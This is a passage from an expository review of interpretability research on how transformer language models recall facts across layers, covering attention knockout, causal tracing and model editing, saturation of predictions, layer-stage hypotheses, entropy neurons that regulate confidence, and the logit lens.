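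An intervention supports the same reading. The researchers picked ten value vectors with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank" and set their activations high while GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, though the model became somewhat less accurate at predicting text in general. Value vectors can therefore steer the output toward a concept. The experiment did not test whether a particular vector links Beats Music to Apple.

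### Getting the answer to the last position

Only attention can move information from "Music" to "by", so blocking it at different depths shows when that transfer matters. Geva, Bastings and colleagues did this with a method they call attention knockout. An attention head gives every available position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Setting the score for "Music" to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the head copies nothing from that position. They did this for all heads at once, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

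Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's tokens reduced the answer's probability by up to 60 percent, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The relation's information therefore reaches the last position before the subject's does. The order was the same for prompts that put the relation before the subject.

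Knockout can miss indirect transfers. Information about Beats Music might move from "Music" to "owned" in an early layer and then from "owned" to "by", and blocking the direct link from "Music" to "by" in a later layer would not stop it.

The researchers then tested whether attention delivers the answer itself. They projected each layer's attention output at the last position onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token matched the model's final prediction. They call a match an extraction event, and the extraction rate is the share of prompts with a match in at least one layer.

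| Component and condition (GPT-2) | Extraction rate |
|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% |
| Attention, subject positions blocked | 30.2% |
| Attention, all other positions blocked | 31.5% |
| Attention, only the last-subject and last positions available | 44.4% |
| MLPs, nothing blocked | 31.3% |

Attention extracts the answer more than twice as often as the MLPs do. This extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment of the subject's vectors. Giving the upper attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer instead cut the extraction rate by up to 50 percent.

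Geva, Bastings and colleagues argue that attention does more than copy a word that already ranks first in the subject's vector. At the moment of extraction, the attribute's average rank in that vector was 999.5, while its rank in the attention output was 1 by definition. As with the average ranks for idioms, however, a few very badly ranked attributes could account for most of the 999.5.

The heads' parameters provide better evidence that attention does more than copy. Each head's learned matrix can be used to map an input token to the output tokens the head favors. For 30.2 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head had the attribute among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The method is approximate because heads in a real run receive enriched vectors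 rather than bare embeddings, but the results suggest that attention heads store some of the associations themselves.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines how four models recall facts that change over time. Swapping the relation in a prompt changed which heads attended to the last-subject position, and this effect was larger than that of swapping the date at every layer. Ablations confirmed that the heads most sensitive to the relation support the correct prediction. The relation thus helps determine which heads draw on the subject's vector, and different heads can extract different attributes from it.

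In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) looked for the relation in the attention outputs at the position just before the answer. They trained linear classifiers to tell five relations apart from five examples of each, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on the separate contributions of the attention heads reached 90 to 91 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65 percent when they used only the part of those contributions that came from the end of the first-named entity. Most of the usable information about the relation therefore comes from other tokens, as the three-step account predicts. However, a classifier's success doesn't prove that the model uses this information. Results also varied widely in a harder test with sixteen relations. For the largest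 Llama model, the score that combines precision and recall was 99 percent for "constellation" and 40 percent for "part of".

### Causal tracing and the editing objection

The three-step account built on an earlier experiment. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) damaged the input and looked for internal states that could restore the answer, rather than removing part of a working network. The method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses the same prompt in every run, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens usually stops the model from predicting it. The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run with one hidden state restored to its clean version.

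The indirect effect of a hidden state h is the probability that its restoration recovers:

IE(h) = P(answer | noisy subject, clean h) − P(answer | noisy subject)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 and found that the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15 of the last-subject position recovered 8.7 points. When they restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that position, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. Restoring states in the upper layers at the last position also had a strong effect, and attention mattered more there.

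In a further test, the researchers restored a state at the last-subject position but kept the later MLPs at that position fixed at their corrupted outputs. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer states evidently help because the middle-layer MLPs process them, and that processing is complete by the higher layers.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall a subject's properties and that attention later copies the result to the last position. *Dissecting Recall* attributed the first step to early MLPs instead and gave attention a larger role than copying. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still presents the same outline, in which MLPs retrieve information at the subject in early layers and attention moves it in late layers.

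To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which makes a small change to one matrix of one MLP so that the vector for "Space Needle" produces a new value that leads to "Paris". In a standard test of such edits on GPT-2, the model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. This seemed to confirm that the edited MLP was where the fact had been stored.

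Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that this inference fails. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and compared the tracing effects with the success of the edits. If tracing finds where a fact is, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

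ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little for other editing methods and for other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

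Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer can override information that the network adds at others. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was originally stored. This objection applies to using edits as proof of location and does not undermine the tracing results, including the importance of the last-subject position.

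Causal tracing is also imprecise about locations. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) applies it to three wordings of the same fact about the Eiffel Tower. The strongest layer was 16 for "is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". If the fact were stored in one layer, the strongest layer should not change with the wording. Causal tracing is better suited to identifying a position and a broad range of layers.

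### Contributions that add up

The extraction rate counts an attention output only if its top token is the final answer. *Summing Up the Facts* reports that most components help without meeting that standard. In the paper, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found that some components raise the scores of tokens for many facts about the Colosseum, others raise the scores of many countries, and "Italy" ranks first because both groups of components raise its score.

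An invented example with two attention heads shows how this works. The numbers are the amounts that each head adds to the logits:

| Token | Head that attends to "Colosseum" | Head that attends to "country of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Neither head ranks "Italy" first, but "Italy" has the highest total when their scores are added. This prompt would still count as one where attention failed to extract the answer if we measured by extraction events.

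The study classifies attention heads by which tokens supply their direct contribution to the answer's logit. In a subject head, the subject's tokens supply more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, and the reverse is true for a relation head. Mixed heads draw substantially on both.

Subject heads extract the same kind of attribute regardless of the relation in the prompt. One of them raises the score of "basketball" even for "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise the scores of a whole category, such as countries or sports, largely regardless of the subject. Replacing the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other runs did not reduce average performance, which suggests that those heads contribute nothing specific to the subject. MLPs at the last position also raise the whole category without favoring the right member. Mixed heads do favor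 the right member, partly because information about the subject has already spread to the relation's tokens.

This account explains why a model's runners-up often include other facts about the subject and other members of the right category. It may also help explain the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A head that extracts B from the vector for A does not help extract A from the vector for B. The researchers describe their evidence on that point as indirect.

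The study is limited by its small, hand-written dataset. It also counts an answer as correct anywhere in the top ten, and its main measure covers only direct contributions to the output. Early results from larger models suggest that their relation heads depend more on the subject. Still, under additive recall, the right token may rank first because partial clues from several layers add up, even if no component has looked up the complete fact.

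### Do other models divide the work in the same way?

Nearly all of this early work used GPT-2, GPT-J and similar models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model answered correctly. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last-subject position again had a large effect. In Qwen-based models, restoring early attention outputs at that position had a larger effect than the older account predicts, and Choe and colleagues concluded that early attention contributes more to recall than the MLPs do in these models.

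A second test gave a different result. The researchers restored hidden states but held either attention or the MLPs at corrupted values in the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the tracing effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention held at corrupted values | MLP held at corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
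| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the Qwen models depend on their MLPs as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates attention's role, because information blocked in one attention layer can take another path. They give more weight to a knockout test that involved zeroing five consecutive layers and counting how many of the model's top tokens resembled attributes of the subject. In the Qwen models, removing early attention caused a large drop in that count.

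Another explanation fits both tests. To identify Beats Music, the network must bring "Beats" to the position of "Music", and only attention can do that. Removing early attention would then ruin the attributes even if the MLPs stored all of them, and restoring it would give the MLPs the uncorrupted name they need. This would explain the heavy loss when the MLP is held at corrupted values, but not the difference between Qwen and Llama. Choe and colleagues considered tokenization and architecture as possible causes of that difference but could not reach a conclusion. The families also don't divide neatly, since Llama-3.2-3B behaved like a Qwen model in the knockout test and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

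*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also weakens the contrast. It applies causal tracing to four models, including a Qwen model and two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. In all four, the main early effect came from the MLPs at the last subject token, and a later effect at the answer position came mostly from attention. Early attention had a secondary effect in Qwen and in Dream, which was built from Qwen's weights. The safest conclusion is that early attention matters unusually much in Qwen models, but whether it matters more than the MLPs depends on the test.

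Diffusion models also show that the three-step account depends on the direction of attention. In GPT-2, "Music" cannot attend to "owned by", because those words come later, so the network has to enrich the subject before it has any information about which attribute the prompt requires. In LLaDA, tokens can attend to later words too. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that when the subject's tokens in LLaDA's first layer could attend only to the words of the relation, 84 percent of that layer's attention effect remained. LLaDA therefore combines subject and relation almost immediately, and the MLPs that follow can work on a vector that already reflects the question.

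### What is the least a network needs to recall facts?

Theorists have built small networks that provably recall facts. In the usual construction, the weights act as an associative memory with an entry for each fact, so the number of weights in the MLP or attention must grow in proportion to the number of facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that stores each subject's facts in its embedding.

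Suppose there are N subjects, each with one answer for each of R relations. A subject's embedding can hold all R answers, each in its own block of numbers. A small MLP then uses the relation in the prompt to keep one block and suppress the others. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this works in a one-layer transformer with embeddings of length proportional to R log N, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount to the length of each embedding. The embeddings store the facts instead of the MLP, but every subject needs its own embedding, so the total number of parameters is similar to that of the older constructions.

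Training produced much the same solution. The researchers taught one-layer transformers random facts about 4,096 subjects. Trainable embeddings of length 128 were enough for perfect recall of up to 16 relations, while embeddings frozen at random values needed a length of at least 512 for 16 relations. The researchers then froze a trained network, invented new facts and wrote them into the subject embeddings. The MLP extracted many of the new answers without further training, so it had learned how to select an answer, not just which answer went with which subject. When the embeddings were too short to hold all the facts, about 80 percent of the wrong answers were true of the subject but belonged to a different relation.

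In a large language model, the enriched vector at the last-subject position could have the same role as this embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for answers there in five pretrained models, using a separate linear map for each relation. They scored each answer by one divided by its rank, so first place earns 1 and second place 0.5. For facts about people, the average score rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer, and the best layers were roughly 50 to 80 percent of the way through the network. This is consistent with gradual enrichment, but it shows only that the answers can be recovered from the vectors. The causal evidence that an MLP selects the answer comes from the small trained networks.

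MLPs aren't necessary. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version with one attention head per relation and no MLP. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer, attention-only network in which a relation head and a subject head jointly determine the answer, much like the additive recall in Pythia. Since such different designs can solve the same task, there is little reason to expect every model family to divide the work between attention and MLPs as GPT-2 does.

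### Why "early" depends on the position

Causal tracing finds its strongest effect around layer 15 of 48, less than a third of the way through GPT-2 XL. In the idiom study, the right token for a fact nears the top only around layer 16 of 24, two-thirds of the way through GPT-2 medium. These results look contradictory if both are supposed to show when a model retrieves a fact.

Tracing detects information being assembled at the end of the subject, while the idiom study's readings detect it arriving at the end of the prompt. In "Beats Music is owned by", early MLPs can make Apple available at "Music" while "Apple" still ranks in the thousands at "by". Its rank at "by" improves when attention in the middle and upper layers moves the information there. For facts, then, the promotion stage at the prediction position reflects how the model delivers and selects an attribute more than how it first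 retrieves it.

It is less clear that idioms follow the same route. "Crying over spilt" has no named subject whose attributes the network could gather in advance, and the idiom study did not trace information between positions.

The extraction results also bear on whether promotion is a distinct process or part of a steady rise in the logits. In GPT-2, the attention output ranked the right answer first in only about two layers per factual prompt, on average. This suggests that promotion is concentrated in a few layers, but an extraction event shows only which token a layer's output ranks first, not how much the layer adds to that token's lead. A layer can rank "Apple" first and barely change its logit, while several layers that never rank it first can together supply most of its lead.

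## What do the upper layers add once the token leads?

In the idiom study's second stage, sharpening, the right token already leads and only its probability grows. The earlier a token takes the lead permanently, the more layers remain for this stage. In their 2022 study of value vectors, Geva and colleagues defined a saturation event as the update after which the model's final token stays first through all the remaining layers. Suppose the lens ranks "cow" first and "dog" third, and the next update puts "dog" first. If "dog" stays first until the output, that update is the saturation event, even if the tokens below it keep changing order.

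### When does the top token stop changing?

The researchers located the saturation event for 10,000 examples of Wikipedia text in a 24-layer GPT-2:

| Layer of the saturation event | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| 1–12 | 12.4% |
| 13–18 | 14.7% |
| 19–22 | 24.3% |
| 23 | 14.5% |
| 24 | 34.2% |

In about a third of the examples, the token the model finally predicts does not rank first until the last layer, so no layers remain that only sharpen the prediction. Only 27 percent of the predictions settle within the first 18 layers. These figures come from ordinary sentences, and memorized endings may settle earlier.

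Saturation is also a strict measure, so a prediction can saturate late even if earlier layers made progress. If "a" and "the" are nearly tied and swap places in layer 24, the prediction counts as saturating there, although both tokens may have led all the others since layer 12.

The layer at which predictions saturate varies between models. In WikiLM, the 16-layer model of Wikipedia text, 26 percent of predictions saturate in the first three layers and only 15 percent in the last. Geva and colleagues used early saturation to save computation by stopping the network when its largest MLP terms resembled those seen in earlier saturation events. This skipped a fifth of the layers on average and gave the full model's answer 94 percent of the time.

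Late settling is still common in newer models. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) applied the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters and found that tokens settled late in most of them.

A model can settle on an answer abruptly, even in a late layer. *The Hard Decision Layer* tracks only the answer letters in four-option multiple-choice questions. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on a set of commonsense questions is 26 percent just before layer 25, which is about chance. It jumps to 87 percent at that layer and ends at 86. The decisive layer was the same for all four question sets in Qwen, and fine-tuning did not move it.

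The jump is less sudden in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy on the same questions rises from 24 to 63 percent at layer 18 of 32 and then climbs to 80 by the end. Every model has such a layer by definition, because it is the layer where the winning option's average rank improves most, so the evidence for a sudden decision is the size of the jump. That evidence comes from a choice between four letters supplied in the prompt, which may work differently from recalling a word.

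### Do the runners-up settle in order?

After the top token settles, the ranking below it can still change. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition of saturation to the second, third and later places. A place saturates when its token stops changing. In one example from the 48-layer GPT-2, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

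Across 60,000 tokens of news text, the places tended to settle in that order, but only modestly. The researchers measured this with a strict version of Kendall's tau that counts ties as disagreements. The score runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for perfect order, and the average was 0.187, so about 59 percent of the pairs of places settled in the expected order. To keep enough layers for the analysis, the researchers left out every prediction whose top token settled after 85 percent of the layers. In the 24-layer GPT-2, the same rule would exclude about 64 percent of the Wikipedia examples.

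Lioubashevski and colleagues argue that the network works through a series of tasks, settling the top-ranked token first, then the second, and so on. A simpler explanation is that sorting alone produces much of this order. When a new token takes first place, the old leader usually drops to second, so a change at the top tends to disturb the places below. A swap between fourth and fifth place doesn't affect the top. Lower-ranked tokens also tend to have closer logits, so small updates reorder them more easily.

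The researchers ran four tests that bear on this:

- **Shuffling.** They shuffled the saturation layers within each prediction 1,000 times, and no shuffle gave as high a score as the real data. This rules out chance, but shuffling also destroys the order that sorting would impose.
- **An untrained network.** A GPT-2 with random weights showed the same order more weakly, with a score of 0.082. The tendency therefore doesn't have to be learned. The researchers attribute it to the transformer architecture, but sorting would explain it too.
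- **A classifier.** From a hidden state alone, a linear classifier identified which of five tasks the network was on with 91.4 percent accuracy, against 20 percent for guessing. They balanced the layers in the training data, so the classifier could not simply read off the depth. In the untrained network it still reached 86.1 percent, where guessing would give 33.3.
- **Transplanted states.** They took pairs of positions in the same text where the model predicted the same token but settled on it at least ten layers apart. They then moved a state from the early-settling position into the next layer at the other one. If the state came from the saturation layer or later, the prediction usually settled at once. If it came from an earlier layer, it almost never did.

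The transplants are the strongest evidence because they change the computation instead of just reading it. But a state taken after saturation already ranks the right token first, while a state taken before saturation usually does not, so transplanting them would give somewhat different results even without an internal switch. It is more informative that the token ranked first in the transplanted state keeps its lead through the remaining layers, even though those layers are working with a different position's context.

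The late ordering carries useful information. When GPT-2's top token was wrong, its second choice was right 32 percent of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17 percent of the time if it did not settle until the last layer. Upper layers thus continue to sort plausible alternatives, which a study that follows only the leading token would miss. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that these layers "adjust margins and competitors".

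### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues proposed a more detailed division of the network than promotion and sharpening. Their hypothesis has four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighboring tokens into words and names | Damage to the first layer ruins the output, and early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the words and their context | Classifiers and patching find more and more information, but the lens shows little progress toward the output |
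| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate next tokens | The lens readings approach the output quickly, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Clear away features that are no longer useful and adjust the final probabilities | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The idea came from experiments in which the researchers deleted single layers or swapped neighboring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The altered models mostly kept 72 to 95 percent of the original's prediction accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But moving the first layer was as disastrous as deleting it, and swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but largely preserved GPT-2's.

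Swapping middle layers did not ruin the model's predictions, which suggests that each layer doesn't need the exact output of the one before. Lad and colleagues infer that many components contribute to a prediction in parallel, so losing one or changing the order rarely changes the result. They suspect that GPT-2 is more robust than Pythia partly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

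Later work supports the contrast between the first layer and the middle ones. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed single layers from GPT-2 medium and ran standard benchmarks with 200 questions each. Removing the sixth layer lowered average accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while removing the first lowered it by 18. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, removing the first layer reduced accuracy from 49 percent to zero. How redundant a layer appears depends on the test, according to the paper.

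*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters and the Qwen 3 family. Layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than those in the first half, and skipping them had little effect on predictions at later positions. This agrees with the view that upper layers mostly refine the current prediction. It is also compatible with the finding that MLP outputs are largest in absolute size near the end of the network, because the residual stream grows too, so a large output can still be a small relative change.

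The evidence for the last two stages comes mainly from the output weights of individual MLP neurons. A neuron here is one term of the MLP sum, and its value vector gives every token a fixed score. Most neurons give no token an especially high or low score, but prediction neurons give a few tokens very high scores, and suppression neurons give a few tokens very low ones.

Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network, peak at about 85 percent of its depth and then become rarer. Suppression neurons are most common in the last few layers. The lens readings start to approach the final output as prediction neurons appear. In some models, the readings keep getting closer, or even do so faster, after prediction neurons become rarer.

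To test the voting idea, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons beat every classifier that used one, and those that used groups of prediction neurons were sometimes more accurate than the model itself. This shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but it does not establish that the model combines them as the classifiers do.

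The stages only partly match those in the idiom study. In GPT-2 large, the average probability of a memorized ending starts to rise steeply 56 percent of the way through the layers, where prediction neurons are becoming common and well before suppression neurons become dominant. Most of what the idiom study calls sharpening therefore overlaps with prediction ensembling. If neurons that promote the right token are still active while its probability rises, the rise may continue the process that made the token the top prediction, which would fit the steady-growth explanation.

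Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, more than one stage can occur at once, and the measurements are averages over many tokens. They single out factual recall as a case that may proceed differently.

### How can confidence change without the ranking?

A model can change a token's probability without directly raising or lowering that token's logit. Some neurons in the last MLP have large value vectors but hardly affect any token's logit directly. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so these neurons presumably do something useful. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how they operate in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

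They are called entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so high entropy means low confidence. The neurons depend on a peculiarity of the unembedding. In the smallest GPT-2, a hidden state has 768 numbers, but the unembedding almost ignores about a dozen of the 768 independent directions in which the state can vary. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely into those directions. Its effect then follows in four steps:

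1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream.
2. The unembedding nearly ignores the addition, so no token gains or loses directly.
3. The addition makes the hidden state longer, and the final normalization divides the whole state by its size.
4. The part of the state that the unembedding does read shrinks, and all the logits shrink with it.

In symbols, let r be the final hidden state, s its size and u_w the unembedding vector of token w. Leaving aside the normalization's fixed offset, the logit is (u_w · r) / s. The neuron adds a vector n for which u_w · n is close to zero for every token, which raises the size to s′. The new logit is

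(u_w · r + u_w · n) / s′ ≈ (s / s′) × the old logit

Every logit is multiplied by the same factor. To halve the logits, the neuron has to double the length of the state. If the vector it adds is at right angles to the original state, that vector must be about 1.7 times as long as the state.

With three invented logits, halving has this effect:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | New probability |
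|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 4 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.67 |
| wine | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.24 |
| water | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |

The order stays the same, but "milk" loses about 23 percent of its probability because its lead over "wine" falls from 2 to 1. If the neuron instead adds less than usual, the state is shorter, the logits grow and the leading token becomes more probable.

Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it holds the size of the state constant. To test for it, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's error, first with the normalization free to respond and then with the size held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two changes were about the same. For six entropy neurons, fixing the size removed much of the change in error, and in some cases nearly all of it.

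Researchers have found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons act partly through the normalization, which carries about 80 percent of their effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2 but about 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. The researchers also found that dropout during training enlarges the set of directions that the unembedding ignores, which may encourage such neurons to form.

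One strong entropy neuron in the smallest GPT-2 slightly increases the model's error when its prediction is right, but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model incorrectly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron activates and limits the error.

The same neuron also responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model can predict each token from its first occurrence, and its confidence rises sharply. When they capped the neuron's activation at its first-half average, entropy fell by up to 70 percent, which shows that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence even though the text was easy to predict. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition also reduced the neuron's activation, so it responds at least partly to those heads.

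The model has strong evidence for one continuation in both repeated and memorized text, but for repeated text that evidence comes from the prompt rather than from training. A separate test would be needed to check whether entropy neurons restrain confidence on memorized idioms in the same way.

### Common words, rare words and late suppression

A model with little information about the next word can rely on how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model moves closer to these overall frequencies as its confidence drops. They identified neurons in the last layer, which they call token frequency neurons, that help control this shift.

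Such a neuron changes the logit of each token w by c × log f_w, where f_w is the token's frequency and c is the strength of the shift. This multiplies the odds of w against another token v by (f_w / f_v)^c. If "the" is a thousand times as common as "milk", c = 0.1 roughly doubles the odds of "the" against "milk", and c = −0.1 roughly halves them. The shift can change the ranking of tokens because it favors some over others, unlike a change in the size of the hidden state.

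One neuron in the Pythia model moves the output toward overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model tends to give common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. When the neuron is active, the model is less confident, and its error on correctly predicted tokens goes up.

Geva and colleagues had already seen signs of suppression in GPT-2's last layers. They examined the scores that the ten largest MLP terms in each layer give to the token currently ranked first. Through most of the 24 layers, the average score is zero or positive. In the last two layers, the scores spread out in both directions, and some large terms strongly suppress the top-ranked token.

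Many of these extreme updates come from about 1.7 percent of the value vectors. Some of these vectors promote common tokens, such as function words, and others promote very unlikely ones. They are most active when the prompt has at most three tokens or when the next token is obvious, such as the period at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that the vectors for unlikely tokens let the prediction pass through with its top candidates unchanged. Slightly raising the probability of a very unlikely token doesn't change which token leads, but it can lower the leading token's probability if enough tokens rise together.

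The final layers lower confidence as well as raise it. Lad and colleagues found that the entropy of the lens readings increases near the last layers in some Pythia models. "Residual sharpening" is a misleading name in those cases, because suppressing the leading token or promoting its rivals flattens the distribution.

### Which of these mechanisms have held up?

The best causal test of entropy neurons is on GPT-2. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced division by the state's size with division by a constant, one normalization at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. The modified model predicted text almost as well as the original. If entropy neurons act through the normalization, they should have no effect in the modified model.

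Holding the three strongest entropy neurons at their average activation increased the error of the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect on the altered model's error. The altered model was also overconfident, with its average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53. Both results fit the proposed mechanism. However, further training alone weakened the neurons in a comparison model that kept its normalization, and Baroni and colleagues think the overconfidence is too large to come only from the loss of these neurons.

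Removing the normalization also made direct logit attribution exact. In the original small GPT-2, its estimates of attention heads' direct effects were off by about 50% on average. Attributions that hold the size of the state constant can thus be quite inaccurate, even for components that don't regulate confidence.

Entropy neurons do not explain every difference in confidence. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can change how confident a model is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for entropy neurons before and after post-training, found largely the same ones with similar weights, and concluded that they cannot account for the change in confidence. The comparison concerns weights, so the same neurons could still be more or less active after post-training. But the results rule out the simplest explanation, that post-training changes confidence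 by creating or removing entropy neurons.

The broader pattern of a late drop in confidence has held up better. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families with up to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt was a short family story ending with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The researchers added up the probabilities the lens gave to 14 possible answers, including "daughter" and "uncle".

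In every model, this total became high about two-thirds of the way through the network. In almost all of them, it then dipped in the final layers, while entropy, which had fallen earlier, rose again. Curth and colleagues suggest that the last layers may improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They did not test which components cause the dip, and the evidence for it relies on the lens's intermediate probabilities being accurate.

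Late changes can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. On the hardest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct word first in up to 50 percent of cases at intermediate layers but only 10 percent at the output, where a blank line of underscores often ranked above it. The researchers attributed this partly to the prompt format, which differed from the one used in post-training. The upper layers adjust a prediction to fit the expected form of the text as well as the evidence for the answer.

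These stories require reasoning, but Curth and colleagues cite a 2024 study of factual recall by Lv and colleagues, who concluded that the final layer counteracts overconfidence there too. This could explain why the probability of recalled facts falls in the late layers in the idiom study. Entropy neurons probably don't cause this fall, because the idiom study's lens leaves out the normalization through which they act. Components that directly lower the leading token's score, or raise its competitors' scores, are more likely causes.

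## Do other ways of reading the layers tell the same story?

Most of the evidence for promotion and sharpening comes from the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's state as if it were the last layer's. If middle layers encode words differently, a word may seem to reach the top of the ranking only when its encoding changes to match the last layer's. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are both designed to correct for this, but they show the output token appearing at different layers.

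### How the logit lens can miss a word

A layer can store a word in a direction that doesn't line up with the word's unembedding vector. Later layers can still use the word, but the logit lens won't show it.

For example, suppose a hidden state has three numbers and there is no normalization. The unembedding uses the first number as the logit of "milk" and the second as the logit of "wine", and doesn't use the third. After "crying over spilt", an early MLP detects the phrase and sets the third number to 4, which gives the state (0, 1, 4). The logit lens ranks "wine" first. A later MLP then adds the third number to the first, so the state becomes (4, 1, 4) and "milk" ranks first. The logit lens shows "milk" rising suddenly at the later layer, although the network had identified the word well before then.

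With real unembeddings, few directions have this little effect on the logits. More often, a stored word affects the logits but raises those of unrelated tokens until a later layer re-encodes it.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues report that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several later models. It gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 on a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, even in a modified version that also ran the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. For example, a lens with this fault would show "spilt" rather than "milk" after "crying over spilt".

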